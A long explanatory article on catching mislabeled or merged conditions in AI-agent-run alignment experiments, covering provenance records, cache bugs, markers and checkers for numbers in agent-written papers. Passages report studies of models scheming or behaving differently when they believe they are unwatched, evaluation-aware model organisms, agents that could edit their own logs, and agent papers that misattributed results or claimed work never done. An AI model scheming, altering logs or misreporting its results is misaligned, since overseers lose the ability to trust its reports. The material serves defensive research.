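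Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* describes a case in which the fault reversed the result. The news site MSN increased the number of rotating cards at the top of its page from 12 to 16, and engagement appeared to fall. The count test failed because too few users remained in the 16-card group. Some users in that group had clicked so much that a filter classified them as bots and removed them. After the team corrected the filter, the extra cards turned out to increase engagement.

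The labels in the MSN experiment were correct, so the problem was selective data loss rather than mixed-up conditions. Alignment experiments can lose results in the same way when long answers time out.

Microsoft's platform shows no results until an experiment passes the count test, with an alarm threshold of p < 0.0005. The threshold has to be lenient because the platform assigns users at random. With 1,000 users meant to be divided equally, a split of 555 to 445 would still pass. *Taxonomy Of Causes*, a catalogue based on the work of Fabijan and colleagues, includes a bug that gave the control group 49.9% of users instead of 50%. Microsoft's test would need roughly 3 million users to detect that bug. A research agent that puts exactly 500 questions to each condition needs no such tolerance, because even one extra answer is an error.

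The chi-square stays at zero if the conditions exchange equal numbers of results. It also stays at zero if they swap all their results, unless the plan gave them different numbers of questions.

### Whether the treatment reached the model

A manipulation check tests whether a treatment had its intended immediate effect, before anyone looks at the outcome of interest. Psychologists use them often. In *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018) found that 204 of 614 articles from five journals included at least one.

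In the deception experiment, the agent could ask the model what happens if it misses the sales target. The pressure prompt includes the answer, while the neutral prompt has no target. If the model gives the same answer in both conditions, both are probably using the same prompt.

Asking a question is also an intervention. Hauser and colleagues cite an experiment in which sadness lowered people's satisfaction with their lives, but the effect disappeared when the researchers first asked them how they felt. Similarly, the question about the sales target would stay in a language model's context for the rest of the conversation. With a model, unlike a person, researchers can easily avoid this by copying the conversation, asking the question in the copy, and letting the original continue undisturbed. The copy's answer shows that the text reached the model, but it is weaker evidence of how the original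 model interpreted it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) raises this point about asking models whether they are being tested, since a model may notice the test only when asked.

Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, provides a real example from alignment research. The study simulated conversations among groups of ten AI agents, with and without a 200-token instruction to behave safely. As a manipulation check, Fukui counted protective words, such as those for objecting to mistreatment. The instruction had to raise the count by a factor of more than 1.2. GPT-4o-mini and a Qwen model both passed in a pilot with three runs per condition. In the main experiment, both failed in both languages:

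| Model | Japanese | English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (earlier studies) | 1.63 | 2.41 |

If the instruction never reached the agents, the conditions would be merged and the ratio would be near 1. That seems unlikely for GPT-4o-mini, because the instruction significantly lowered the study's index of harmful group behaviour in English (p = 0.012). For Qwen, the index did not change significantly in either language. Fukui interprets the failures as a sign that models respond to the same instruction in different ways, but concedes that the instruction may have had no influence on these two models. Nothing in the paper points to a mix-up, but an assertion on the text of each request could show whether the program sent the instruction, which the word counts alone can't do.

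### Markers

A marker is a harmless behaviour that only one condition should show. For example, the developer of the tuned model could add a few training examples that answer a made-up question, "What is the harbour code for Velm?", with "seven-amber". The agent then mixes ten versions of the question (the probes) into each condition. Unlike the lying adapter, this marker is part of the real adapter, so it disappears if that adapter fails to load.

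Suppose that the marker appears in 95% of the tuned model's answers to the probes and 5% of the base model's. Each marked answer is then 19 times as likely to come from the tuned model. The check passes if at least seven of the ten answers labeled "tuned" have the marker and at most three of those labeled "base" do. Treating the answers as independent, the binomial distribution gives these probabilities:

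| What happened | Marked answers expected under "tuned" | Marked answers expected under "base" | Chance that the check passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 9.5 | 0.5 | 99.8% |
| Full swap | 0.5 | 9.5 | Less than 1 in a trillion |
| Adapter missing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 in 12 million |
| One-fifth of results exchanged each way | 7.7 | 2.3 | 67% |

Ten probes are therefore enough to catch a swap or a merge, but they miss this partial mixing two times in three. With 100 probes per condition and cutoffs of 88 and 12, the check would catch it more than 99% of the time. The real chances are less extreme than those in the table, because ten versions of one question tend to succeed or fail together.

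This marker separates the two models but not the two prompts. A second marker could separate the prompts if each system prompt contained its own meaningless reference number and a probe asked the model to repeat it. Each of the four conditions would then have a unique combination of markers.

Existing differences between models can also serve as markers, with no extra training. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses them to check whether companies that resell access to AI models deliver the model the customer pays for. If a reseller substitutes a cheaper model, an experiment comparing models could attribute the cheap model's behaviour to the expensive one. The method asks obscure numerical questions at the edge of what the genuine model knows. That model reliably repeats the same answers, often wrong ones, while other models tend to answer differently. The method first measures how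 often the genuine model disagrees with its own stored answers, then tests whether the suspect service disagrees with them more often.

Across 16 commercial services, Fang and colleagues detected all 155 substitutions by a model of similar or lower price. They also compared each service with itself, in effect an A/A test, and raised no false alarms in 16 attempts. In simulations where another model handled 15% of requests, they detected the substitution 95% of the time. However, most of the models compared were quite different from each other. The method may be worse at distinguishing a base model from its fine-tuned version, because the two share most of their knowledge.

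### How sex-linked genes exposed mislabeled samples

Biologists have used sex as a natural marker to measure how often laboratories mix up samples. The gene XIST is active only in females, and the genes KDM5D and RPS4Y1, on the Y chromosome, are active only in males. Studies of gene activity measure all three regardless of topic, so anyone can compare the sex the genes indicate with the sex in the study's records.

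Toker, Feng and colleagues (2016), in *Whose sample is it anyway?*, did this for 4,160 human samples from 70 public datasets. They sorted the samples into two groups by the activity of the three genes, set aside 34 ambiguous ones, and confirmed every mismatch by hand. They found 83 mislabeled samples, only 2% of the total but spread over 32 of the 70 datasets (46%). A later and larger analysis, *Large-scale labeling and assessment of sex bias in publicly available expression data*, found similar rates, with mislabeling in 2% of human samples and 52% of studies.

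A mismatch could mean that somebody swapped two tubes or recorded the wrong sex. Toker and colleagues distinguished these explanations using four further datasets, in which different laboratories had analysed brain tissue from the same group of people. A wrong entry in the shared records would have caused the same mismatch in every laboratory. Instead, one laboratory had one mismatch and another had five, all for different people, and those people's samples were correct in the other laboratories, so the samples themselves had probably been mixed up.

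The marker can't detect a swap between two samples of the same sex. Grinberg (2015), in *Highlight report*, estimates that about half of all mix-ups would show when a dataset has similar numbers of both sexes, which suggests a true rate nearer 4% than 2%. The genes also don't always identify sex correctly. In *Large-scale automated detection reveals pervasive sex imbalance in biomedical research*, an automated method using nine such genes agreed with the recorded sex for 97% of samples. The remaining 3% presumably includes errors in both the method and the records, which is why confirming mismatches by hand matters.

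Some of these mix-ups are between the conditions of an experiment, though most are not. The *Consensus Pituitary Atlas*, which combines studies of the mouse pituitary gland, found five samples labeled with the wrong sex. Two of them, a male labeled female and a female labeled male, came from a study of how a high-fat diet affects males and females differently, where sex was one of the conditions.

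These error rates come from human laboratories handling physical samples, so they don't carry over to AI agents. The relevant lesson is that the errors stayed in published data until somebody checked a fact that every file already contained.

### Two scheming detectors that gave wrong answers

Known-answer tests can also find faults in the scorer, which checks on condition labels will not catch. In 2026 a research team described two such faults in its own work on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goal while appearing to cooperate. The team told models that they were either under evaluation or in real use, and measured whether they misbehaved more when they thought nobody was testing them.

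OpenAI's o1 appeared to do so, with a difference of 0.40, the largest in the project. The team read the transcripts and found that some tasks began with an empty results file. The scorer checked this file after the model's first turn, when the model had only read it, and recorded a secret violation because the required entries were missing. Nothing the model did later could remove the violation. Of 712 affected runs, 676 were false alarms, and the corrected difference for o1 was zero.

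A negative control would have exposed the bug in minutes. A dummy program that reads the file and then completes the task correctly should score zero violations, but here it would have scored one every time. An A/A test would probably have missed the bug, because the false alarms would have affected both halves about equally.

The other fault made models look passive. In one scenario, a model learns that its company is about to deploy a harmful system. The detector counted only secret actions, so it gave Claude Opus 4.6 a response rate of 12%. The model had actually responded in all 60 runs, usually by objecting openly in its report. The team nearly dropped another model, Minimax-M3, as unresponsive, although it responded in about 80% of these runs.

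A transcript of a model objecting openly would have been a good positive control, because the detector would have returned "no response". But a researcher might not have thought of it, since the detector was correct by its own definition. A researcher with that definition in mind would naturally have tested the detector on an example of secret sabotage, and it would have passed.

The team replaced the detector with a classifier that separates secret responses, open responses and no response. They tested it on 35 transcripts that one person had labeled by hand, and every response label matched. With only 35 transcripts, the true error rate could still be as high as about 8%.

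### How these tests can mislead

Training a marker into a model may change the behaviour under study. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as when to recommend buying a car. Their general chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the base model's, and their reasoning scored 46.7% on a scale where 100% means a judge cannot tell it from the base model's. A gentler training method using pairs of better and worse answers undid much of the damage.

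These rules were more demanding than one made-up harbour code, but the risk is the same. If only the tuned model has the marker, a change in deception could come from the marker. Training another adapter on the marker alone and running it through the experiment would test for this. That adapter should score 5% and 10%, like the base model.

A model may also respond differently to probes than to the real questions. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognises a test. The model added the symbol on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but in only 0.2% of runs of Agentic Misalignment, the blackmail evaluation that Prism studied. Part of that gap is intended, since the model may not recognise the blackmail scenario as a test. But even when the system prompt said the scenario was a test, the rate rose only to 0.4%. An agent that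 checked this marker on exam questions would therefore learn almost nothing about whether it works in the blackmail runs.

The agent's program may send probes through a separate function, in which case they can reach the right model while the real questions go to the wrong one. Fang and colleagues face a deliberate version of this problem, because a dishonest reseller that recognises the probes can send only those to the genuine model. In an alignment experiment, the probes should be in the same file as the real questions, in random positions and the same format, and the analysis script should separate them only at the end.

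The expected result of an experiment can't serve as the known answer, because it is the hypothesis being tested. If an agent assumes that fine-tuning on deceptive data must make a model more deceptive, and treats the opposite result as proof of swapped labels, the experiment can't test that assumption. Fukui's study has a milder form of this problem, because the protective words used for the manipulation check also enter the indices that measure the outcome. The MSN team also expected a particular result, that more cards would increase engagement. It had a sound reason to doubt the opposite result only because the user counts were wrong, and those counts should have matched the plan whichever version people preferred.

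## Recording which run produced each result

Assertions and known-answer tests check a program while it runs, but someone who doubts a result a month later needs its provenance, a record of which model, data, code and settings produced it. According to *Beyond fabrication*, the right question about a number in an agent's report is "which run produced it?"

The record for the 40% figure in the deception experiment has to start with each individual answer. The figure summarises 500 answers, and in partial mixing some of them come from the wrong condition, so the name of a run is not precise enough.

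### What to save with each answer

This row comes from an invented output file, written by a program whose adapter failed to load:

    condition   tuned-pressure
    run         r-0412
    code        c81e
    weights     9f2c
    prompt      77a0
    question    137
    seed        2048
    scorer      v3
    time        2026-12-01 14:02:11

The four-character strings are shortened hashes, the same fingerprints that the assertions used. Changing one character of a file changes its hash completely. The plan lists 9f2c for the base model and 41d7 for the tuned one, so this row is enough to show that the label is wrong. Each of the other fields lets a checker rule out a different fault:

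| Field | What a checker can rule out |
|---|---|
| Run identifier | Rows left over from earlier work, like the old files that entered one of Meiklejohn's calculations |
| Hash of the code | Conditions that went through different versions of the program |
| Hash of the weights | A missing adapter, the wrong adapter or exchanged models |
| Hash of the final prompt | A failed text replacement or exchanged system prompts |
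| Question number | Missing, repeated or unequal questions |
| Seed | An answer that a rerun cannot reproduce |
| Scorer version | A difference that comes from a change in the scorer |
| Time | Answers older than the adapter that supposedly produced them |

The seed is the number that determines the program's random choices. With the same seed, weights, prompt and settings, a rerun of question 137 should give the same answer, although small differences in GPU arithmetic sometimes change it.

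A short database query then summarises the file:

    SELECT condition, weights, COUNT(*)
    FROM answers GROUP BY condition, weights

For a correct experiment, the query returns four lines, each with a count of 500 and the planned weights. If 100 of the base model's answers under the pressure prompt were swapped with 100 of the tuned model's, the query returns six lines, two of them with a count of 100.

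A hash identifies a file exactly but doesn't show what the file is for. Showing that 41d7 is the adapter trained on deceptive data requires a separate record of the training run, with hashes of its data, code and starting weights. The results table also needs a record, with hashes of the answers file and the analysis script. A checker can then trace the 40% back to 500 rows, then to one set of weights, and then to the training data.

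### Declared and observed provenance

The weights field is useful only if the program computes it from the model in memory. These two lines look equally careful:

    row["model"] = settings["model"]
    row["weights"] = fingerprint(model)

The first copies what the settings file says, which is declared provenance. The second describes what the program loaded, which is observed provenance.

Suppose a script loads the adapter for the "base" conditions and leaves it out for the "tuned" ones. The first line then writes "tuned" beside 1,000 answers from the base model. The settings file, rows, file names and final table all take the name from the same place, so comparing them won't reveal the error. Only the second line produces a value that can show the label is wrong.

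vLLM keeps the adapters in memory beside the base model, so a hash of everything in memory would be the same for both conditions. The row therefore needs the adapter name from the request as the program sent it, and the hash of the file that the server loaded under that name.

An agent that calls a commercial model over the internet can't hash the weights. It can save the model name and the response identifier that the provider returns, but these are weaker evidence. *Caching*, a manual page for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework Inspect, warns that many model names are aliases that can later refer to a newer version. A name that includes the release date is safer.

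### A cache that returns the wrong model's answers

Programs that reuse saved answers, as in the A/A example, do so to save time and money. They keep the answers in a cache and file each one under a key. Suppose the agent builds the key from the prompt alone:

    key = sha256(system_prompt + question)

The agent tests the base model first. The cache is empty, so the model generates 1,000 answers, 500 under each prompt. The agent then loads the tuned model correctly and asks the same questions under the same prompts. All 1,000 keys are already in the cache, so the program returns the base model's answers and never calls the tuned model. The measured deception rate for both models is therefore 5% under the neutral prompt and 10% under the pressure prompt. Fine-tuning appears to have no effect under either prompt, although its true effects are 5 and 30 points.

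The order of the runs determines which model's answers appear in both conditions. If the tuned model goes first, both models appear to deceive in 40% of cases under pressure. An early trial can also mix the two models' answers. Say the agent tried 100 pressure questions on the base model, then ran the full experiment starting with the tuned model. The tuned condition gets 100 answers from the trial and generates the other 400. The base condition then finds all 500 in the cache. Both show about 34%, which is neither model's true rate. In the distortion formula, *a* is one-fifth and *b* is four-fifths, so they add up to 1 and the measured difference is zero.

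Checking the weights just before each call would not catch this. The tuned model is in memory, so its weights hash matches the plan, but the program takes the answer from the cache. If the program saved the hash at that moment, the row would contain 41d7 beside an answer from 9f2c. When a model generates an answer, the program should cache the text with the weights hash and a new response identifier, then copy both into the row every time it reuses the answer.

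The correct key contains everything that can change the answer:

    key = sha256(json.dumps([weights, final_prompt, settings, seed]))

Here `weights` is the observed hash, including any adapter, and `settings` holds the temperature and similar options. If the old key has already done its damage, this query exposes it:

    SELECT a.condition, b.condition, COUNT(*)
    FROM answers a JOIN answers b
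      ON a.response_id = b.response_id
    WHERE a.condition < b.condition
    GROUP BY a.condition, b.condition

The query lists every pair of conditions that share an answer. It returns nothing for a sound experiment. For the faulty one, it returns 500 shared answers between "base-neutral" and "tuned-neutral", and 500 between "base-pressure" and "tuned-pressure". It does not detect a swap, because swapped conditions need not share any answers.

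Several real evaluation tools, including the widely used benchmark program lm-evaluation-harness, use cache keys that leave out the model. The source code in its *LM Base Class* builds the key from the request's type and arguments, so two models' results stay separate only if each model has its own cache file. Its *CLI Reference* shows that the user chooses the start of that file's path, and an agent that used one path for both models could merge their results. Two features reduce the risk of an unnoticed merge. The program does not cache answers generated with random sampling, and it logs how many requests it answered from the cache, which should be zero for a model's first run.

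FlagEvalMM, which tests models on images as well as text, uses a hash of the question as its cache key and relies on a separate database for each model. lmms-eval's *Response Cache* lists the task, the item and the generation settings as parts of the key, but not the model. lmms-eval separates models by directory instead, and for one of its caches, *Response Cache* describes the identity behind the directory name as "best-effort".

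Inspect's cache key is better because it includes the model's name and server address, the full prompt, the generation settings, the available tools and the repetition number. It doesn't include the weights, though, and saved answers last a week by default, so an agent that retrains an adapter without renaming it could get the old adapter's answers for several days. Inspect lets users add their own labels to the key, and a hash of the weights would be a good one to add. NVIDIA documents a caching component that flags each reused answer, which would let a checker count the reused answers in each condition.

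### A standard vocabulary for provenance

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a general model of provenance called PROV. It has three basic types. An *entity* is a thing such as a file, a model or a number. An *activity* is something that happens over a period of time, such as a training run. An *agent* is whoever or whatever bears responsibility for an activity, which can be a person, an organisation or a program. Named relations connect them. For the 40%, part of the record might be:

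    figure-40    wasGeneratedBy      analysis
    analysis     used                scores
    scores       wasGeneratedBy      scoring
    scoring      used                answers
    answers      wasGeneratedBy      generation
    generation   used                adapter-41d7
    generation   wasAssociatedWith   research-agent

A checker or a program can follow these lines from the figure to the adapter. Because the vocabulary is standard, the same program can read records from different laboratories.

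PROV specifies the form of a record, but the record's accuracy depends on whoever writes it. If a script writes "generation used adapter-41d7" because the settings file lists that adapter, the record is valid PROV but still only declared provenance, and in the cache example it would be false.

### What current tools record

An experiment tracker, such as MLflow, is a program that stores the parameters, measurements and output files of many runs in one place. The experiment's own code usually supplies the parameters, so if that code swaps the names of two conditions, the tracker can store their runs under the wrong names.

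MLflow's documentation describes an add-on that receives events from Inspect while an evaluation runs. The add-on includes a function that matches the questions in two logs and tests whether the scores differ significantly. After the cache merge, that function would find no significant difference, just as it would if fine-tuning really had no effect.

Inspect saves most of what a row needs by itself. The fields in UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* compare with the list above as follows:

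| Needed | What Inspect's log contains |
|---|---|
| Run | An identifier for the run and a unique one for each question's execution |
| Code | The Git commit (a saved version of the code) and a flag for uncommitted changes |
| Weights | The model's name, server address and arguments, but no hash |
| Final prompt | The messages, and the raw request for some calls |
| Question | Its identifier and the number of the repetition |
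| Seed | Part of the generation settings |
| Scorer | Its name and arguments, and the versions of installed packages |
| Time | Start and end for each question |

The flag for uncommitted changes matters with agents because they often edit a script and rerun it without committing the change. The recorded commit then doesn't match the code that ran. An agent's pipeline could block new runs while the flag is set.

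The log also records some of what actually ran. It lists every case in which Inspect fell back from the requested model to another one, which the settings file would not show. It lacks a hash of the model's weights, but a user can add one to the log's free-form metadata field.

By default, Inspect keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*. The first few requests are enough to show that a script left out the adapter from the start, but not to show partial mixing that begins at question 300, after an interruption. Researchers can set an option to save every call. For most major providers, Inspect also keeps an identifier for each request, so a researcher can ask the provider about that request.

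Newer work adapts provenance to agents. *AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026) packages a research session into a file that others can open. Among the recent systems it lists, PROV-AGENT adds an agent's interactions to the provenance of a larger workflow, and AgentTrails uses the history of an agent's actions to work out how files depend on one another. *TRACEs* (2026) writes the provenance record inside every output file instead of in a separate database. This would help if an agent swapped the names of the "base" and "tuned" files, because each file would still contain the record of where it came from.

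### Connecting claims to evidence

These tools trace results as far as a file or a table. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Argonne National Laboratory, extends the record to the sentence in the paper. It treats each scientific claim as an object with its own identifier, alongside drafts, tables, code and logs. Each claim has evidence bindings, which specify the file it relies on, the field to read and the value found there. A checker then adds a verdict, such as "supported" or "contradicted", and its own version number.

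The claim that fine-tuning raised deception under pressure from 10% to 40% would have two bindings, one to the base-pressure cell and one to the tuned-pressure cell. If the agent had copied 10% from the tuned-neutral cell, the first binding would point to the wrong condition even though the number was right. Yin and colleagues keep this kind of link separate from derivation, because a sentence can come from an earlier draft without any support in the data. They also require every claim in the final paper to have evidence, a failed check or an explicit mark that it is unsupported.

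In one of the paper's examples, a draft gives an accuracy of 87.4 but the log has 84.7. The example is hypothetical, because the paper describes a design and reports no working system or measurements. It suggests giving reviewers papers with and without such traces and timing how long they take to find the unsupported claims, which would be a good test. The records could be exported to PROV, with claims and files as entities and the steps between them as activities.

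In *VeriGraph*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to analyse data while building a graph of its evidence. The software links computed values automatically by comparing the program's variables before and after each step and parsing the code. The model adds two other kinds of link itself, using the command `bind` to attach a sentence to a computed value and `infer` to derive a new claim from earlier ones and give its reason. A conclusion is traceable if every claim in it has a path back to the raw data.

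The main measurement is the grounding rate, the share of an answer's claims that a language model judges to be supported by the evidence a system exposes. VeriGraph reached 87.6%, 9 points above GPT-5.4, which had the best rate among the other systems at 78.5%. The paper's headline lead of 14 points is over Claude Opus 4.5. On answer accuracy, VeriGraph and Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly the same, at 73.7 and 73.2.

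A system can have a high grounding rate and still perform poorly. When VeriGraph was trained without complete worked examples, its grounding rate rose to 95%, but its overall score fell to 37.8 and its score on one benchmark fell from 73.6 to 6.2. It made well-supported statements that did not answer the questions.

None of these experiments concerns mixed-up conditions, and the graph would miss many of them. Suppose the agent runs this line:

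    bind(rate, "deception rate of the tuned model under pressure")

As Jin and colleagues point out, the software checks that `rate` exists but not that the description is true. If the raw data is a file of base-model answers named "tuned", the claim is false even though it can be traced all the way back to the data. To catch this error, the graph would have to begin at the model call and include the observed weights as one of its sources.

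### Storage, editing and unread logs

Row-level records take little space. At about 400 bytes a row, the deception experiment's 2,000 answers need less than a megabyte. Full transcripts are larger, and Inspect's logs can reach several gigabytes. Each call to the model in a conversation includes all the earlier messages, so saving every call in full for a 100-message conversation means storing 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 messages. UK AISI reports that storing repeated messages once and compressing the file better made logs about ten times smaller on typical agent benchmarks.

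A program only needs to hash a model's weights when the model loads and again whenever something replaces its weights or adapter. A model with 8 billion parameters usually takes up 16 gigabytes, which a computer might hash in about 16 seconds, so hashing it before each of 2,000 calls would add nearly nine hours.

A more serious problem is that the agent can often edit the log. Inspect has a function for correcting scores that keeps the old value and records who changed it and why. But its manual also describes how to open a log, change anything in it and save it, which leaves no such history. An agent might edit a log this way with good intentions, for example to "fix" a label that looks wrong.

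Yin and colleagues suggest a hash chain, among other protections. Each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

hash *n* = H(hash *n* − 1, row *n*)

If the agent changes row 300, that row's hash changes, and the chain no longer matches from there on. An agent that can rewrite the whole file can also recompute the whole chain, so the latest hash has to be stored somewhere the agent doesn't have permission to write. The chain can only reveal changes made after the program wrote the record, so it won't catch the program saving the wrong weights.

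Finally, a record helps only if someone checks it. Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, tested a related problem with agents that revise papers, using a program that recomputes each number in the text from the raw data. They planted 138 errors in 24 papers and varied how the check ran. When the main writing agent could call the check as an optional tool, as many errors remained as with no check, but none remained when the check ran automatically after every edit. Results for the optional tool varied by writing model, but the automatic check also removed every error for the two other models tested.

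The planted errors were wrong numbers in the text, and PaperAnchor would not detect merged conditions. If the file labeled "tuned" holds the base model's answers, the recomputed 10% still matches the 10% in the paper. The finding about when checks run probably still applies to provenance. A research agent is unlikely to query its own log unprompted, so the two queries above belong in the script that has to succeed before the analysis starts.

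The work on provenance for agents offers no direct evidence that keeping such records reduces errors. Yin and colleagues measured nothing, and Jin and colleagues did not compare the same experiments with and without records. The nearest comparison in Jin and colleagues' paper is between two ways of training the model, which scored 65.4 overall when rewarded only for its final answer and 73.7 when also rewarded for working code and sound inferences. Building a good record may have improved the analysis, but the extra reward for working code could also explain the gain.

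## Tracing the numbers in a paper to the right condition

Even when a record links every answer to the right weights, the agent can still make a mistake when it copies the results into a paper. For example, it might write the base model's rate in the tuned model's row. The most direct evidence of agents mixing up conditions comes from this step, because anyone with the paper and the agent's files can compare the numbers in them.

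### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Most of that evidence comes from *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which 21 of 135 agent-written papers passed an integrity check. Ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, supplied 15 of their own papers and an unpublished follow-up idea for each. The papers covered fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Each of nine agents attempted all 15 follow-ups, with access to the original paper, code and data, and no time limit. GPT-6 Astra then judged each new paper against the agent's files.

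No paper met every requirement the scientists set. Of the 21 that passed the integrity check, GPT-6 Astra wrote 11, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 4. Another 114 failed, many for more than one reason: 90 did not match their own code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent never did.

In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of mathematical function at two settings each, but its launch script covered only one of the settings. The agent built its completion check from the launch script's list, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned runs had never started. This is a missing condition rather than a mixed-up one. An assertion that every planned condition is present would have caught it, but only if the assertion took its list of conditions from the plan instead of the launch script.

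A number that contradicts the evidence could be an invention, or it could be a real result from some other experiment. *Beyond fabrication* separates the two. The research team sampled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and looked for the source of each one in the agent's files:

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A result file gives this value for the quantity that the paper describes | 158 |
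| Wrong source | The value occurs only for a different experiment, metric, run or statistic | 47 |
| Not found | Nothing in the available files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, or an error in extracting the text | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were misattributed. The sample deliberately included many numbers that an automatic checker had approved, and correcting for this lowers the misattributed share to 81%. With the same correction, about three in ten of the numbers in one part of the sample had no proper support. The other six unsupported numbers had no source, but the agent didn't necessarily invent them. Some are quoted from earlier literature, and the agent seems to have calculated others while writing and never saved them.

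Only some misattributed numbers come from the wrong condition, as the team's examples show:

| What the paper reports | Where the value occurs | Condition mixing? |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity (a measure of accuracy) of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The baseline's run | Yes |
| Error of 0.144 for the control that received raw input | The condition with a learned encoder | Yes |
| Error of 0.045 for the proposed encoder | A standard deviation from a run of a different variant | Yes, and also the wrong statistic |
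| An average over three runs | The result of one run | No |
| A cost multiplier of 1.57 | A log line saying that a step took 1.57 seconds | No |
| A result of 0.1000 for an encoder | A setting in a configuration file | No |

The 81% is therefore not a rate of condition mixing, and the team did not count how many numbers fell into each pattern. The example in the first row has the effect of a merge. If the paper also reports the baseline's correct fidelity of 0.9992, the two methods look equally good, whatever the proposed method actually scored.

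Two members of the research team labeled the numbers. They agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers they both labeled, after one annotator revised four labels that broke the written rules. When the same annotator relabeled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, five labels changed, all to "wrong source", so the count of misattributed numbers may be slightly too low.

In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) traced several such errors to their cause. They had five automated research systems write 75 papers about problems in computer systems, such as how to spread language models across GPUs. They then reran the programs submitted with 12 papers from each research system and compared the resulting scores with those in the text. For Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2, seven of the 12 scores did not match.

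In four of the seven, the score belonged to a different version of the program. One paper's chosen program scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, which came from an ablation (a test that changes or removes one part of a method to see what it contributes). The model that wrote the papers had received summaries from every stage of the project, including ablations, and took its number from the wrong stage. Meng and colleagues call this cherry-picking, but one of the four papers reported a score 4.7% lower than its program's real one, which looks more like confusion. Either way, the papers reported one condition's result under another's name. If the writing model received only the chosen program's main score, it would have no other version's score to report.

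### Why finding the number in the files proves little

An automatic search of the agent's files for each number in the paper can't catch a misattributed number, because such a number is in the files by definition. In the labeled sample, this search accepted 50 of the 53 unsupported numbers. It accepted 95% of those in the part the team used for development and 87% of those in the part it held back.

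The search would also accept many made-up numbers. Suppose an agent's files contain 5,000 percentages, spread at random from 0.0 to 99.9. There are 1,000 possible values with one decimal, so the chance that a made-up percentage matches none of the 5,000 is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. False matches are nearly as common in real files. Nguyen and Bagci altered every decimal number in papers from ten code repositories and searched the repositories for the altered values. They found matches for 91% of the altered numbers and 95% of the genuine ones.

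In the deception experiment, an agent that swaps two cells would write that fine-tuning cut deception under pressure from 40% to 10%. The sentence passes the search because both numbers are in the results file. The search doesn't check what each number describes, so it can't detect swapped labels.

Older tools check only the paper itself. *Beyond fabrication* describes statcheck, which recalculates the p-values in psychology papers from the test statistics printed beside them. In a 2016 study that covered about a quarter of a million p-values, around half of the papers had one or more that did not match the printed statistics. A related method, the GRIM test, checks whether an average is possible given the number of participants. In the deception experiment, every rate is a count out of 500 answers, so it must be a multiple of 0.2%, and a rate of 34.3% is impossible. Neither tool would detect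 swapped labels, because 40% and 10% are both possible rates and swapping them doesn't change the p-value for the difference between them.

### Matching the words as well as the value

The checker in *Beyond fabrication* tests whether a number belongs to the result that the sentence describes. It uses no language model and has three steps:

1. **Value.** It searches the result files for entries that round to the printed number. An entry of 0.0804 matches a printed 8.04%. It ignores the agent's code and notes, because a number there is not evidence that an experiment produced it.
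2. **Context.** It compares the words around the number with the words in the entry's name and file path. For a number in a table, it uses the row label, column heading and caption.
3. **Decoys.** It repeats the search with up to ten false values, made by moving the last digit up or down by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. The real number has to score higher than every decoy, which guards against chance matches in files full of similar results.

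The context score is

score = shared words / √(distinct words in both × words in the claim)

and the checker certifies a number if the score is at least 0.12 and beats all the decoys.

One paper gives a quantum system's "half-chain entropy", a measure of how strongly its two halves are linked, as 0.8749. The better of two matching values in the files is 0.87487, named "half_chain_entropy_bits". It scores 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the checker certifies the number. Another paper reports 0.1000 for an encoder that works on raw sensor data. That value occurs 24 times in the files, but the best match is a training setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker doesn't certify it. The annotators had labeled the entropy traceable and the encoder's result misattributed.

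Across the labeled sample, the checker certified 85 numbers, of which 78 (92%) were traceable. The context score alone raises the share of traceable numbers among those accepted from 77% to 92%. The decoys reduce the share of deliberately false values that the checker certifies from 19% to 1.3%.

The checker is conservative and certifies only about 23% of the numbers that report results. Most of the uncertified numbers were still traceable (57% in one part of the sample and 72% in the other), so treating every uncertified number as an error would usually be wrong. The checker often failed to certify traceable numbers because the sentence contained several numbers, which diluted the match, or because another entry in the files scored higher.

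The formula can also miss a mix-up between conditions with similar names. Suppose an agent writes, "Under pressure, the base model's deception rate was 40.0%," but the 40.0% is the tuned model's rate, stored under "tuned/pressure/deception_rate". The sentence has five content words (pressure, base, model, deception, rate) and shares three of them with the entry. The sentence and the entry have six distinct words between them, so the score is 3 / √(6 × 5), or 0.55. This is far above 0.12, so the checker certifies a number from the wrong condition unless the files happen to contain a decoy value.

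The checker makes this mistake because it starts from the value and skips the entry that best fits the sentence. That entry, "base/pressure/deception_rate", would score 0.80, but it holds 10.0%. A check for condition labels should therefore find the best-fitting entry first and then compare its value with the printed one.

### What a language model adds as a checker

The team also gave Claude Opus 5.5 what the annotators saw: the labeling guide, the text around each number and the three best-matching entries. It recognised 95% of the traceable numbers, while the checker certified 49%. But it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, all of them misattributed, while the checker accepted seven. The model is therefore better than the checker at confirming traceable numbers but worse at catching misattributed ones.

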